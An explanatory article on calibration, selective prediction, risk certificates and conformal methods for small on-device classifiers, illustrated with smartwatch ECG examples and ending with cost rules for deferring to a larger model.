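# Reliable uncertainty estimates in small on-device neural networks, and when they justify not using a larger model

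## What a model's uncertainty is and how its quality is measured

Uncertainty estimation is the part of machine learning that deals with how far to trust a model's individual answers. A model with an uncertainty estimate returns each answer with a confidence, a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the answer is to be correct. Low uncertainty means high confidence. These estimates are important for small neural networks, such as those on a watch or a phone. Such networks need little computation per answer and keep the data on the device, but they make more mistakes than a large model in a data centre. If their confidence picks out the likely mistakes, the device can keep the answers with high confidence and withhold the rest. Researchers call this selective prediction, and Rabanser (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, traces it back to work by Chow in 1957.

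The electrocardiogram (ECG) app on the Apple Watch can either classify a heart rhythm or abstain. The wearer holds a finger on the watch's crown for 30 seconds while the watch records the heart's electrical activity. An algorithm then labels the recording as sinus rhythm, which is regular, or as atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm. Apple's support page lists other possible results, including "inconclusive" and, in the app's second version, "poor recording". A connected device can also defer, which means passing the input to a larger model or to a person.

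Apple's algorithm is proprietary, but *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints* (Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) openly describes a research counterpart, a neural network that labels ten-second stretches of ECG on a wearable's own chip. The paper counts a decision as correct if the system accepts a usable recording and gets every diagnostic label right, or if it rejects a recording that contains heavy noise or a disease absent from the training data. A wrong diagnosis and a needless rejection both count as failures, which is sensible for a device that is allowed to withhold a diagnosis.

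### How small is "small"?

On-device models run on hardware that differs in memory by a factor of many thousands.

| Device | Working memory | Power in use |
|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | 8 KB to 512 KB | about 1 mW to 600 mW |
| Phone | 8 GB to 12 GB | up to about 10–12 W |
| Laptop with a graphics chip | 16 GB, plus 6 GB on the graphics chip | about 34 W running a language model on battery |
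| One data-centre processor (Nvidia H100) | 80 GB | 700 W |

The microcontroller row comes from *What changes after deployment?* (2026), a survey of learning on such chips. The survey's power figures are mostly estimates from datasheets. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) gives about 128 KB as typical. The phone and laptop figures come from *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026), and the data-centre processor comes from *Collaborative Learning of On-Device Small Model and Cloud-Based Large Model* (Niu, Ding and colleagues, 2025).

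These limits determine which models a device can run. The narrowest ECG classifier that Ibrahim and colleagues deployed needs 54 KB of working memory, while the full-width version needs 210 KB and would not fit on the typical 128 KB chip. Small language models, meaning those with up to roughly 14 billion parameters, can run on phones or laptops, but the largest are better suited to laptops. Even at 4 bits per parameter, a 14-billion-parameter model takes up about 7 GB, nearly all the memory of an 8 GB phone. Models meant for phones are smaller, and Niu and colleagues give the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 as examples. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that Tummalapalli and colleagues ran takes up less than 1 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

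Power is just as limited. One published ECG patch runs on 1 mW in total, or 10 millijoules every ten seconds. That has to cover sensing, storage, radio and classification, plus any extra computation for an uncertainty estimate.

### From scores to probabilities

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

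$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest $p_k$ becomes the answer, and that largest value is usually taken as the model's confidence. If a model gives three heart rhythms scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top probability to 0.87 without changing the answer or the order. The formula doesn't tie either top probability to how often the answer is right.

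Training tends to raise a network's confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident in those correct answers. They compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the 5-layer network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

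The evidence is too thin to conclude that small networks are more trustworthy than large ones, and size is clearly not the only factor. When Guo and colleagues varied depth and width, even their smallest networks showed some miscalibration. Later work by Minderer and colleagues, which *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites, found that vision transformers, a newer design, tend to have more accurate confidence than convolutional networks on familiar inputs.

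Another weakness of softmax is that it can't assign probability to "none of these". If a patient has a heart disease that was absent from the training data, the probabilities of the diseases in the training data still add up to 1, and one of them may be high.

### Noise in the data and gaps in the model

A model can be uncertain because the input is ambiguous or because the model has not learned enough. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2023) reviews 53 papers on signals such as ECG and sets out this standard distinction. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with the best possible model and unlimited training data. A disconnected electrode, for example, causes it because the signal no longer contains the information. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, for instance when patients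 or sensors differ from those in its training data. More data, a better model or a human expert could reduce it.

Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, pooled results from 18 studies. The watches' algorithms detected 86% of atrial fibrillation cases, and trained medical staff reading watch traces detected 96%. The gap is only approximate because the studies vary a lot, but it suggests that many of the algorithms' misses were epistemic, meaning that a better reader could have avoided them because the information was in the trace.

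If a system makes several predictions for the same input, it can try to split the two kinds apart. For one yes-or-no label, let $p_1, \dots, p_T$ be the predicted probabilities and $\bar p$ their average. Ibrahim and colleagues compute, for each label, and then add up:

$$u = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h(p_t), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Here $h$ is entropy, which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. The first term measures total uncertainty, the second estimates the aleatoric part, and the difference, $u$, is the epistemic part. If two predictions both equal 0.5, the total entropy and the average entropy are both 1 bit, so $u$ is 0 and all of the uncertainty is estimated to be aleatoric. If the predictions are 0.99 and 0.01 instead, their average is still 0.5, so the total is still 1 bit, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. Then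 $u$ is 0.92 bits, which means that nearly all of the total uncertainty comes from disagreement between the predictions.

In principle, the device could use this distinction to decide what to do next. A larger model can help with epistemic uncertainty, whereas a ruined recording needs a second attempt. Apple's labels roughly follow this distinction. "Poor recording" comes with advice to keep still and try again, while "inconclusive" can mean that the app does not cover the rhythm. However, de Jong and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot adequately separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in classification, because the two estimates move together and high aleatoric uncertainty can hide the epistemic part.

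The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the model's input. De Jong and colleagues point out that filtering the signal more heavily turns epistemic uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty for the model that receives it. A small device often has to shrink its input to save memory. A larger model may therefore be able to resolve uncertainty that is irreducible for the small one, provided the device sends the original recording.

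### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. Among 100 answers with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. As a formula, with $c$ for confidence:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

No finite test set contains enough answers at exactly 0.8 to check this directly, so researchers sort the answers into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 0.9. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in it:

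$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero means perfect calibration. However, ECE groups answers into bins, and an overconfident answer and an underconfident one in the same bin cancel out. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* cites a finding by Kumar and colleagues that ECE tends to be too low for this reason, and adds the Brier score as a check.

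The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of $(c - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the true class. NLL penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. Before averaging, an example adds 4.6 if the model gave the true class a probability of 0.01, but only 0.7 if it gave 0.5. Lower is better for both scores. Both depend on calibration, accuracy and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so a better score doesn't show which of the three improved.

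### Discrimination, coverage and selective risk

For deciding which answers to keep, the sorting matters most. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one correct and one wrong answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the version with ties, which count half:

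$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{correct}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{correct}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but a device has to use a particular one. Coverage is the share of inputs that the small model answers because its confidence reaches the threshold. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Neither number means much without the other because, as *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (2026) notes, a classifier can always look better by declining the difficult cases.

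Leaving out unclassified recordings can make the watch look much more accurate. Apple reports that the app detected 98.3% of atrial fibrillation cases in a trial of about 600 people, but only among recordings that it could classify. *Detection of Arrhythmias Using Smartwatches*, a literature review, describes an independent study of 734 patients by Racine and colleagues. Without the unclassified recordings, the watch detected 88% of atrial fibrillation cases and correctly cleared 98% of the other patients. With unclassified recordings counted as errors, the figures fell to 69% and 81%. Dividing these lower figures by the higher ones gives the coverage, which was about 78% for patients with atrial fibrillation and 83% for those without. Counting every abstention as an error understates the watch's performance if a doctor then reads the trace, but leaving abstentions out overstates it. Reporting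 coverage next to selective risk avoids both problems.

### Ten predictions, two models

A model can be well calibrated without discriminating between its correct and wrong answers, or discriminate well while being poorly calibrated. Suppose two models each label ten recordings as atrial fibrillation or not, and each gets seven right. The flat model gives every answer a confidence of 0.70, which matches its accuracy but doesn't help identify the wrong answers. The overconfident model's confidence is never below 0.91, well above its accuracy, but all its correct answers score higher than its wrong ones.

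| | Flat model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 7 correct answers | 0.70 each | 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96 |
| Confidence on the 3 wrong answers | 0.70 each | 0.93, 0.92, 0.91 |
| ECE (ten bins) | 0 | 0.26 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| NLL | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Selective risk at 70% coverage | 30% on average | 0% |

The flat model wins on ECE, Brier score and NLL, and it is useless for choosing what to defer. Any threshold keeps all ten answers or none. Deferring three at random leaves the expected error rate at 30%. With the overconfident model, a threshold of 0.95 keeps the seven correct answers and defers exactly the three mistakes, even though a user who took "0.92" at face value would be badly misled. (The bin problem shows up here too: with twenty bins instead of ten, the overconfident model's ECE rises from 0.26 to 0.29.)

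The overconfident model is also easier to repair, because developers can use some labelled examples to rescale its confidence after training. According to *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), no rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can add discrimination that a model lacks, so it would not help the flat model. This is a reason to be careful with studies that report only calibration measures. For example, *UR2M* (Jia, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) presents a microcontroller system that uses an uncertainty threshold to decide when to stop computing, and evaluates its uncertainty by Brier score, NLL and ECE. All three are informative, but none isolates the ranking that the threshold relies on.

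Even perfect ranking can raise accuracy only so far, because it doesn't change how many of the model's answers are correct. If a model is right on a share $p$ of all inputs and answers a share $c$ of them, its accuracy on those answers is at most $p/c$. The overconfident model above, for example, must make at least one mistake if it answers eight recordings. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) applies this limit to language models diagnosing rare diseases. At 10% coverage, the limit ranged from 7% to 46% for eight small models. Qwen-32B ranked its own answers best among the models with limits this low, with an AUROC of 0.90, but its accuracy at that coverage could not exceed 43%.

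### Trusting the estimate and choosing the model

Labelled test data can show whether a small model's confidence is trustworthy, as long as the test inputs resemble the ones the model will meet in use. Whether to rely on that confidence instead of calling a larger model also depends on how often the larger model is right on the same inputs, how much energy, time and money the call takes, and how it affects privacy, none of which these measures include.

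The two answers can easily differ. Suppose a larger model would get 72% of the recordings right, compared with the flat model's 70%, but would use a hundred times the energy. Keeping the flat model's answers may well be the better choice, even though its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Or suppose a loose electrode caused all three of the overconfident model's mistakes. Its confidence separates them perfectly from its correct answers, but a larger model would receive the same ruined traces, so the patient would do better to record again.

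## Proofs of what a confidence threshold can guarantee

In the ten-recording example, the overconfident model ranked its answers perfectly but reported confidences that were far too high. After training, developers can correct such confidences using a calibration set, made up of labelled examples that the network did not see in training. They can also use one to choose a threshold and prove a limit on how often answers with confidences above it will be wrong. The proofs use only the model's outputs and the correct labels, so they apply both to a heart-rhythm classifier on a watch and to a model in a data centre.

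### Three adjustments made after training

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's raw scores by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With $T = 2$, the earlier scores of 4, 2 and 0 go back to 2, 1 and 0, and the top probability falls from 0.87 to 0.67. The answers, and therefore the accuracy, stay the same. Guo and colleagues chose the $T$ that gave the lowest negative log-likelihood on the calibration set. On CIFAR-100, this cut the expected calibration error of their 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of the 5-layer network from 4.9% to 2.0%. Developers find $T$ once, in advance, so the device needs only one extra multiplication per class.

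Fitting the temperature is easy, but it can go wrong on a small calibration set. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that exactly one temperature is best if the calibration set contains at least one mistake. If it contains none, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, which pushes every confidence towards 1. The paper mentions a simple safeguard, which is to forbid temperatures below 1 so that the adjustment can never make the model more confident.

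Platt scaling works on a single confidence $c$ and has two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\hat c = \sigma\bigl(a \cdot \text{logit}(c) + b\bigr), \qquad \text{logit}(c) = \log\frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logit turns a confidence into a real number, with 0.5 becoming 0, and $\sigma$ turns it back. The slope $a$ stretches or compresses the confidences, and $b$ shifts them all up or down. Temperature scaling of a single confidence is the special case $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$.

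Isotonic regression doesn't assume any particular formula for the curve. Among all functions $g$ that never decrease, it picks the one with the smallest total squared error on the calibration set:

$$\min_{g \text{ non-decreasing}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(g(c_i) - y_i\bigr)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Isotonic regression produces a step function. Suppose four answers have confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and only the one at 0.7 is wrong. Isotonic regression changes the first two confidences to 0.5 and the last two to 1.

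### Why rescaling doesn't improve the trade-off

Suppose an adjustment $g$ is strictly increasing, meaning that a higher confidence always stays higher afterwards. If the device used to keep answers with $c \ge t$, it can now use $g(t)$ as its threshold, and it will keep exactly the same answers:

$$g(c) \ge g(t) \iff c \ge t$$

Conversely, for any threshold on the adjusted scale that keeps at least one answer, let $t$ be the lowest original confidence among the answers it keeps. The threshold $t$ on the original scale keeps the same answers, so both scales allow the same retained sets. Coverage and selective risk depend only on which answers the device keeps, so the adjustment leaves the whole trade-off between them unchanged. AUROC also stays the same because it uses the confidences only to rank the answers.

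For example, applying $T = 3$ to the overconfident model's confidences lowers the equivalent threshold from 0.95 to 0.73. The lowest-ranked correct answer falls from 0.96 to 0.74 and the highest-ranked mistake from 0.93 to 0.70, so the device still keeps the seven correct answers and defers the three wrong ones. The benefit of calibration is that a developer can choose a threshold by the accuracy it represents.

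Isotonic regression is not strictly increasing, so the proof does not cover it. In the example with four answers, the device could originally keep the answer at 0.7 and defer the one at 0.6, but the adjustment gives both a confidence of 0.5, so no threshold can separate them. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, count isotonic regression among the methods that leave the accepted answers unchanged, which is true only if it creates no ties. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, prefers Platt scaling for this reason.

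Temperature scaling can also change the order of inputs by confidence if the softmax covers three or more classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two inputs. The first has scores of −2, −3 and −3, and the second has scores of 0, −0.1 and −3. Their top probabilities are 0.58 and 0.51 at $T = 1$, but 0.41 and 0.43 at $T = 3$, so the second input then ranks higher. This happens because a higher temperature mostly raises the probabilities of classes well behind the leader, and the first input has two of those. Such swaps need finely balanced scores, so Rabanser and Papernot expect little improvement from them. The swaps cannot happen with two classes or with a single confidence per answer.

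### When no temperature is enough

Some models never report a confidence below 0.5, even on tasks where most of their answers are wrong. Shen proves that temperature scaling cannot calibrate such a model on those tasks. If a confidence $c$ is above 0.5, its logit is positive, and dividing the logit by any positive temperature $T$ keeps it positive. The adjusted confidence therefore stays above 0.5, and so does the average confidence $\bar c$, while accuracy is below 0.5.

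The ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, because overconfident and underconfident bins can cancel out in the overall averages but not in the ECE. With $A$ for accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} \;\ge\; \bigl|\bar c - A\bigr| \;>\; \tfrac{1}{2} - A$$

A model that is right 30% of the time therefore has an ECE above 0.20 at every temperature. Raising $T$ towards infinity brings the ECE close to this lower bound but never below it. In Shen's experiment, eight of the 22 combinations of language model and task ended up within about a percentage point of their own lower bounds.

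The bound does not apply to Platt scaling because $b$ can be negative. With $a$ close to zero and $b = -0.85$, Platt scaling gives every answer a confidence of about 0.30, which matches the accuracy. The result is calibrated but very similar to the flat model, whose confidence could not be used to identify a single mistake.

The bound applies to models that give one confidence per answer, such as a language model that writes "90%" after its reply. A softmax over $K$ classes behaves differently because, as Guo and colleagues note, its top probability approaches $1/K$ at high temperatures. With four classes, the top probability can fall toward 0.25.

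### A certificate for selective risk

Calibration on past examples doesn't by itself limit the error rate on future ones. If 29 calibration examples passed a threshold and the model got them all right, its true selective risk might still be 5%, since a model with that risk would get all 29 right about 23% of the time. The standard Clopper-Pearson bound gives the highest plausible value for the true risk.

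Suppose that the developers fix the threshold in advance and that it retains $n$ calibration examples, $k$ of them wrong. Let $R$ be the true selective risk at this threshold. If the examples are independent, each retained one is wrong with probability $R$, so the chance of seeing at most $k$ errors is

$$F(k; R) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} R^j (1-R)^{n-j}$$

This chance falls as $R$ rises. The upper bound $U$ is the value of $R$ at which the chance equals a small number $\delta$, such as 0.05. If the true risk were higher than $U$, the chance of seeing so few errors would be less than $\delta$. If all $n$ examples are wrong, $U$ is 1.

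The bound fails only when the calibration set contains unusually few errors for the true risk $R$. Let $k^*$ be the largest number of errors for which $F(k^*; R)$ is below $\delta$. Then $U$ is lower than $R$ exactly when the calibration set contains at most $k^*$ errors, which happens with probability $F(k^*; R) < \delta$. So the true selective risk is at most $U$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. If no threshold has a low enough $U$, the developers get no certificate and the device should defer every input.

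The error-free case has a simple solution. With $k = 0$, only the first term of the sum remains:

$$(1-U)^n = \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad U = 1 - \delta^{1/n}$$

For a risk limit of 10% and an assurance of 95%, $0.9^n$ must be at most 0.05, where $n$ is the number of examples. The smallest such $n$ is 29, which gives a bound of 9.8% on the risk. Without a safeguard, temperature scaling fitted to the same 29 examples would push every confidence towards 1.

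One error among the retained examples raises the number needed for the certificate from 29 to 46, and five errors raise it to 103, even though the observed error rate is then below 5%.

### The price of choosing a threshold

Developers usually want to try several thresholds and use the one with the highest coverage, but each extra threshold adds another chance of being misled by luck. If each of 20 bounds has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be far higher than 5%. The usual remedy is the union bound, by which the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances. Using $\delta/20 = 0.0025$ for each threshold keeps the total at or below 5%, but raises the number of error-free examples needed for a 10% limit from 29 to 57.

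| Selective risk limit | Error-free retained examples, one fixed threshold | Error-free retained examples, choosing among 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 27 |
| 10% | 29 | 57 |
| 5% | 59 | 117 |
| 1% | 299 | 597 |

These numbers include only the retained examples. If the threshold has a coverage of 40%, the developers need about 143 labelled examples to retain 57.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the correction by using binary search to find the threshold. With about 5,000 calibration images they examine 13 thresholds, so they divide $\delta$ by 13. For a classifier with 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they set a risk limit of 1%, to hold with 99.9% probability. The classifier then answered 78.6% of the test images, with an error rate of 0.92%. Their proof sketch has a gap because it treats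 each threshold as fixed in advance, although from the second step on the choice of threshold depends on the labels. A correction that counts every threshold the search could have reached would close the gap, but would leave a smaller $\delta$ for each. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the error rate stayed below the calculated bound at all six risk limits.

*Learn then Test* (2021) describes fixed-sequence testing, which avoids dividing $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. The developers choose an order beforehand, for instance from the strictest threshold to the most lenient, and stop at the first one that fails. To certify any unsafe threshold, they would first have to pass the first unsafe one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$. Each test can therefore use the full 5%, and 29 error-free examples are enough again. However, the strictest threshold also retains the fewest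 examples. If it retains only 20, it fails and the procedure certifies no threshold, so it makes sense to start with one that retains enough examples to pass.

None of this depends on the size of the model, but a weak model can answer fewer inputs within the same risk limit. Even if its confidence scores rank every correct answer above every wrong one, a model with 70% accuracy can answer at most 78% of inputs under a 10% risk limit, because 0.70 divided by 0.90 is about 0.78. A model with 45% accuracy can answer at most half. The flat model would have to defer every input, because its selective risk is 30% whenever it answers at all.

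### Conformal prediction

A device can also return several possible answers. Conformal prediction produces a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Let $\alpha$ be the share of misses the developers will tolerate, here 10%. Split conformal prediction, the simplest version, has three steps.

1. For each of the $n$ calibration examples, calculate a score that is high when the model did badly. A common choice is $s_i = 1 - p_{y_i}(x_i)$, one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
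2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and let $q$ be the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples, this is the 90th score.
3. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most $q$:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - p_y(x) \le q \,\}$$

The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. Independent examples from the same source satisfy it. As *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the rank of the new example's score is then equally likely to be any position from 1 to $n+1$. With 99 calibration examples, the new score has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 of the 100 scores. Whenever it is, it is no higher than $q$, and the set contains the correct label. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False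 Positives* (2022) gives the general version:

$$P\bigl(y_{\text{new}} \in C(x_{\text{new}})\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

(Papers on conformal prediction call this probability "coverage", which is different from the share of inputs that the small model answers.)

The argument does not depend on the network's accuracy, but a weaker model produces larger sets. Suppose two models both give three heart rhythms probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for a recording. If the first did well on the calibration set and has $q = 0.4$, its set includes only rhythms with a probability of at least 0.6, which leaves one. If the second did worse and has $q = 0.85$, the cut-off is 0.15 and its set contains two. A model that gave each rhythm a probability of one third for every recording would always return all three, so the guarantee would hold but the wearer would learn nothing about their heart rhythm.

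If a system accepts the small model's answer when the set contains a single label and defers otherwise, the 90% guarantee does not carry over to the accepted answers. Suppose that 50 of 100 recordings get a set with all three rhythms, which can't be wrong, and the other 50 get a single label, which is wrong for 10 of them. The sets contain the correct rhythm for 90 of the 100 recordings, but the selective risk is 20%. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines the two ideas in a method that first rejects some inputs, leaving them to a person or a more specialized model, and then builds prediction sets with a guarantee for the accepted ones.

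### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control extends the same reasoning to other kinds of error. It needs a loss between 0 and 1 for each example that can only stay the same or fall as a setting $\theta$ becomes stricter. For a device that can abstain, $\theta$ can be the confidence threshold, and the loss can be 1 if the device gives a wrong answer and 0 if it gives a right one or withholds it. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, writes the rule in a form equivalent to this:

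$$\hat\theta = \inf\left\{\theta : \frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta)}{n+1} \le \alpha \right\}$$

The chosen setting is the most lenient one at which the average loss over the calibration examples and the new example would be at most $\alpha$, even if the new example had the worst possible loss, 1. With 99 calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, it can allow at most nine wrong answers on the calibration examples.

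To prove the guarantee, suppose the new example's loss is also known, and let $\theta^*$ be the most lenient setting at which the average loss over all $n+1$ examples is at most $\alpha$. The rule for choosing $\hat\theta$ uses the highest possible loss for the new example, so $\hat\theta$ is at least as strict as $\theta^*$, and the new example's loss is no higher at $\hat\theta$ than at $\theta^*$. The examples are interchangeable at $\theta^*$, so the new one's expected loss there equals the expected average loss, which is at most $\alpha$.

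For this loss, the guarantee limits the share of *all* inputs that get a wrong answer. Selective risk can be much higher. A device that answers one input in five and gets half of those answers wrong still meets a 10% limit.

Selective risk does not fit the theorem because it can rise as the threshold becomes stricter. If a device keeps ten answers and one is wrong, its selective risk is 10%. If a stricter threshold then removes five of the correct answers, the risk doubles to 20%. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the method, proves that the guarantee can fail almost completely for losses that rise and fall in this way.

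One general repair, which *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also describes, replaces each example's loss with its highest value at the current setting or any stricter one. This does not work for selective risk. The standard way to express a selective risk limit of $\alpha$ as an average loss assigns 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right one and $\alpha$ to an abstention. A strict enough threshold withholds any answer, so after the repair every right answer has a loss of $\alpha$ at every threshold. The average on the calibration set can then never fall below $\alpha$, and adding the worst case for the new example always pushes it over the limit, so the device would have to defer everything, however good the model is.

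Angelopoulos instead measures how much the loss changes when one example is left out of the calibration set, and lowers the target loss by that amount. If the model ranks its answers reasonably well, removing one example barely moves the threshold, so the correction is small. In a test with 1,000 ImageNet photographs for calibration and a target accuracy of 90%, the correction was only 0.006. It raised accuracy on the retained answers from slightly below 90% to slightly above. Angelopoulos estimates the correction by resampling the calibration set and has not proved that this estimate is reliable, so a developer who needs a firm limit on selective risk is better off with Clopper-Pearson, although the model will probably abstain more often.

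### Assumptions and averages

All these guarantees require the calibration examples to resemble the inputs the device will receive later. Conformal methods assume exchangeability, and the Clopper-Pearson proof assumes independent examples from the same distribution. A new sensor or a different group of patients can break both assumptions.

Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantees apply only to average error rates. Clopper-Pearson bounds the average error rate over all the answers the device keeps, with 95% confidence over the random choice of calibration set. Conformal guarantees also average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a particular device an error rate above $\alpha$.

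Average risk can stay within a limit even when the model makes many errors on one subgroup. Suppose that 90% of the retained recordings come from patients for whom the model is wrong 5% of the time, and the other 10% from patients for whom it is wrong half the time. The selective risk is 9.5%, which satisfies a 10% limit. If the second group's share grows to 20%, the risk rises to 14%. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that a single threshold exceeded its risk limit in up to 47% of trials after such a change in the mix of groups.

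Developers can certify a threshold for each group separately if they can tell which group an input belongs to, but this takes more data. To certify one fixed threshold for each of five groups, with a 10% error limit and 95% assurance that all five meet it, they need 44 error-free retained examples from every group. The separate thresholds that Salem and colleagues propose also lowered coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points in their two main comparisons.

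Making the groups ever smaller does not lead to a guarantee for each individual input. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs by Vovk, Lei and Wasserman that such a guarantee is impossible for arbitrary continuous data. So a wearer can't conclude from a 90% guarantee that the watch's current reading has a 90% chance of being correct, unless the developers assume more about the data.

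## The cost calculation behind accepting a small model's answer

A certificate can show that a device's answers will be wrong at most 10% of the time, but whether 10% is low enough depends on what else the device could do with the input and how much that would cost. If the small model's confidence is calibrated, the device can often decide by comparing that confidence with a single threshold.

### Chow's rule

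The simplest alternative is to withhold the answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right one costs nothing and an abstention costs $c$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, giving it costs $1-p$ on average, so the device should answer when

$$1-p \le c \iff p \ge 1-c$$

This is Chow's rule, named after Chow, who wrote *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, the device should answer when the top probability is at least 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact value above the threshold doesn't matter, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that abstaining is worthwhile only if the penalty is low enough. With two possible labels, the top probability is never below 0.5, so the device should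 always answer if the penalty is more than 0.5.

### The threshold for deferral

If the device can call a larger model, it has to allow for that model's mistakes as well as the price of the call. Let $r$ be the large model's error rate and $d$ the price of a call, measured in the same units as errors. Accepting the small model's answer costs $1-p$ on average and deferring costs $r+d$, so the device should accept when

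$$p \ge 1-(r+d)$$

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derive this threshold in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*. Chow's rule is the special case in which the larger model is always right. The threshold leaves out the resources needed to run the small model, because the device has already used them by the time it has a confidence to compare with the threshold.

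Suppose the large model is wrong 8% of the time, and the developers would tolerate two extra mistakes to avoid 100 calls to it. Each call then carries a penalty of 0.02, so deferring counts as a 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 chance of error, and the device should accept the small model's answers when their confidence is at least 0.90. With no penalty for calls, the threshold would be 0.92, the large model's own accuracy.

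*Improved Decision Module Selection for Hierarchical Inference in Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2024) provides a rough check of the rule. With a penalty of 0.5 for each call to the large model, the threshold with the lowest total penalty for a tiny classifier was 0.55 before calibration and 0.5 after. The rule's formula also gives 0.5 if the large model is almost always right.

### How much poor calibration can cost

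The rule compares costs correctly only if $p$ is the true probability of a correct answer. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let $P$ be the confidence on a random input and $\eta(P)$ the true share of correct answers at that confidence. Compared with an ideal device that sees the same confidences but knows $\eta$,

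$$\text{extra loss} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\eta(P)-P\bigr|$$

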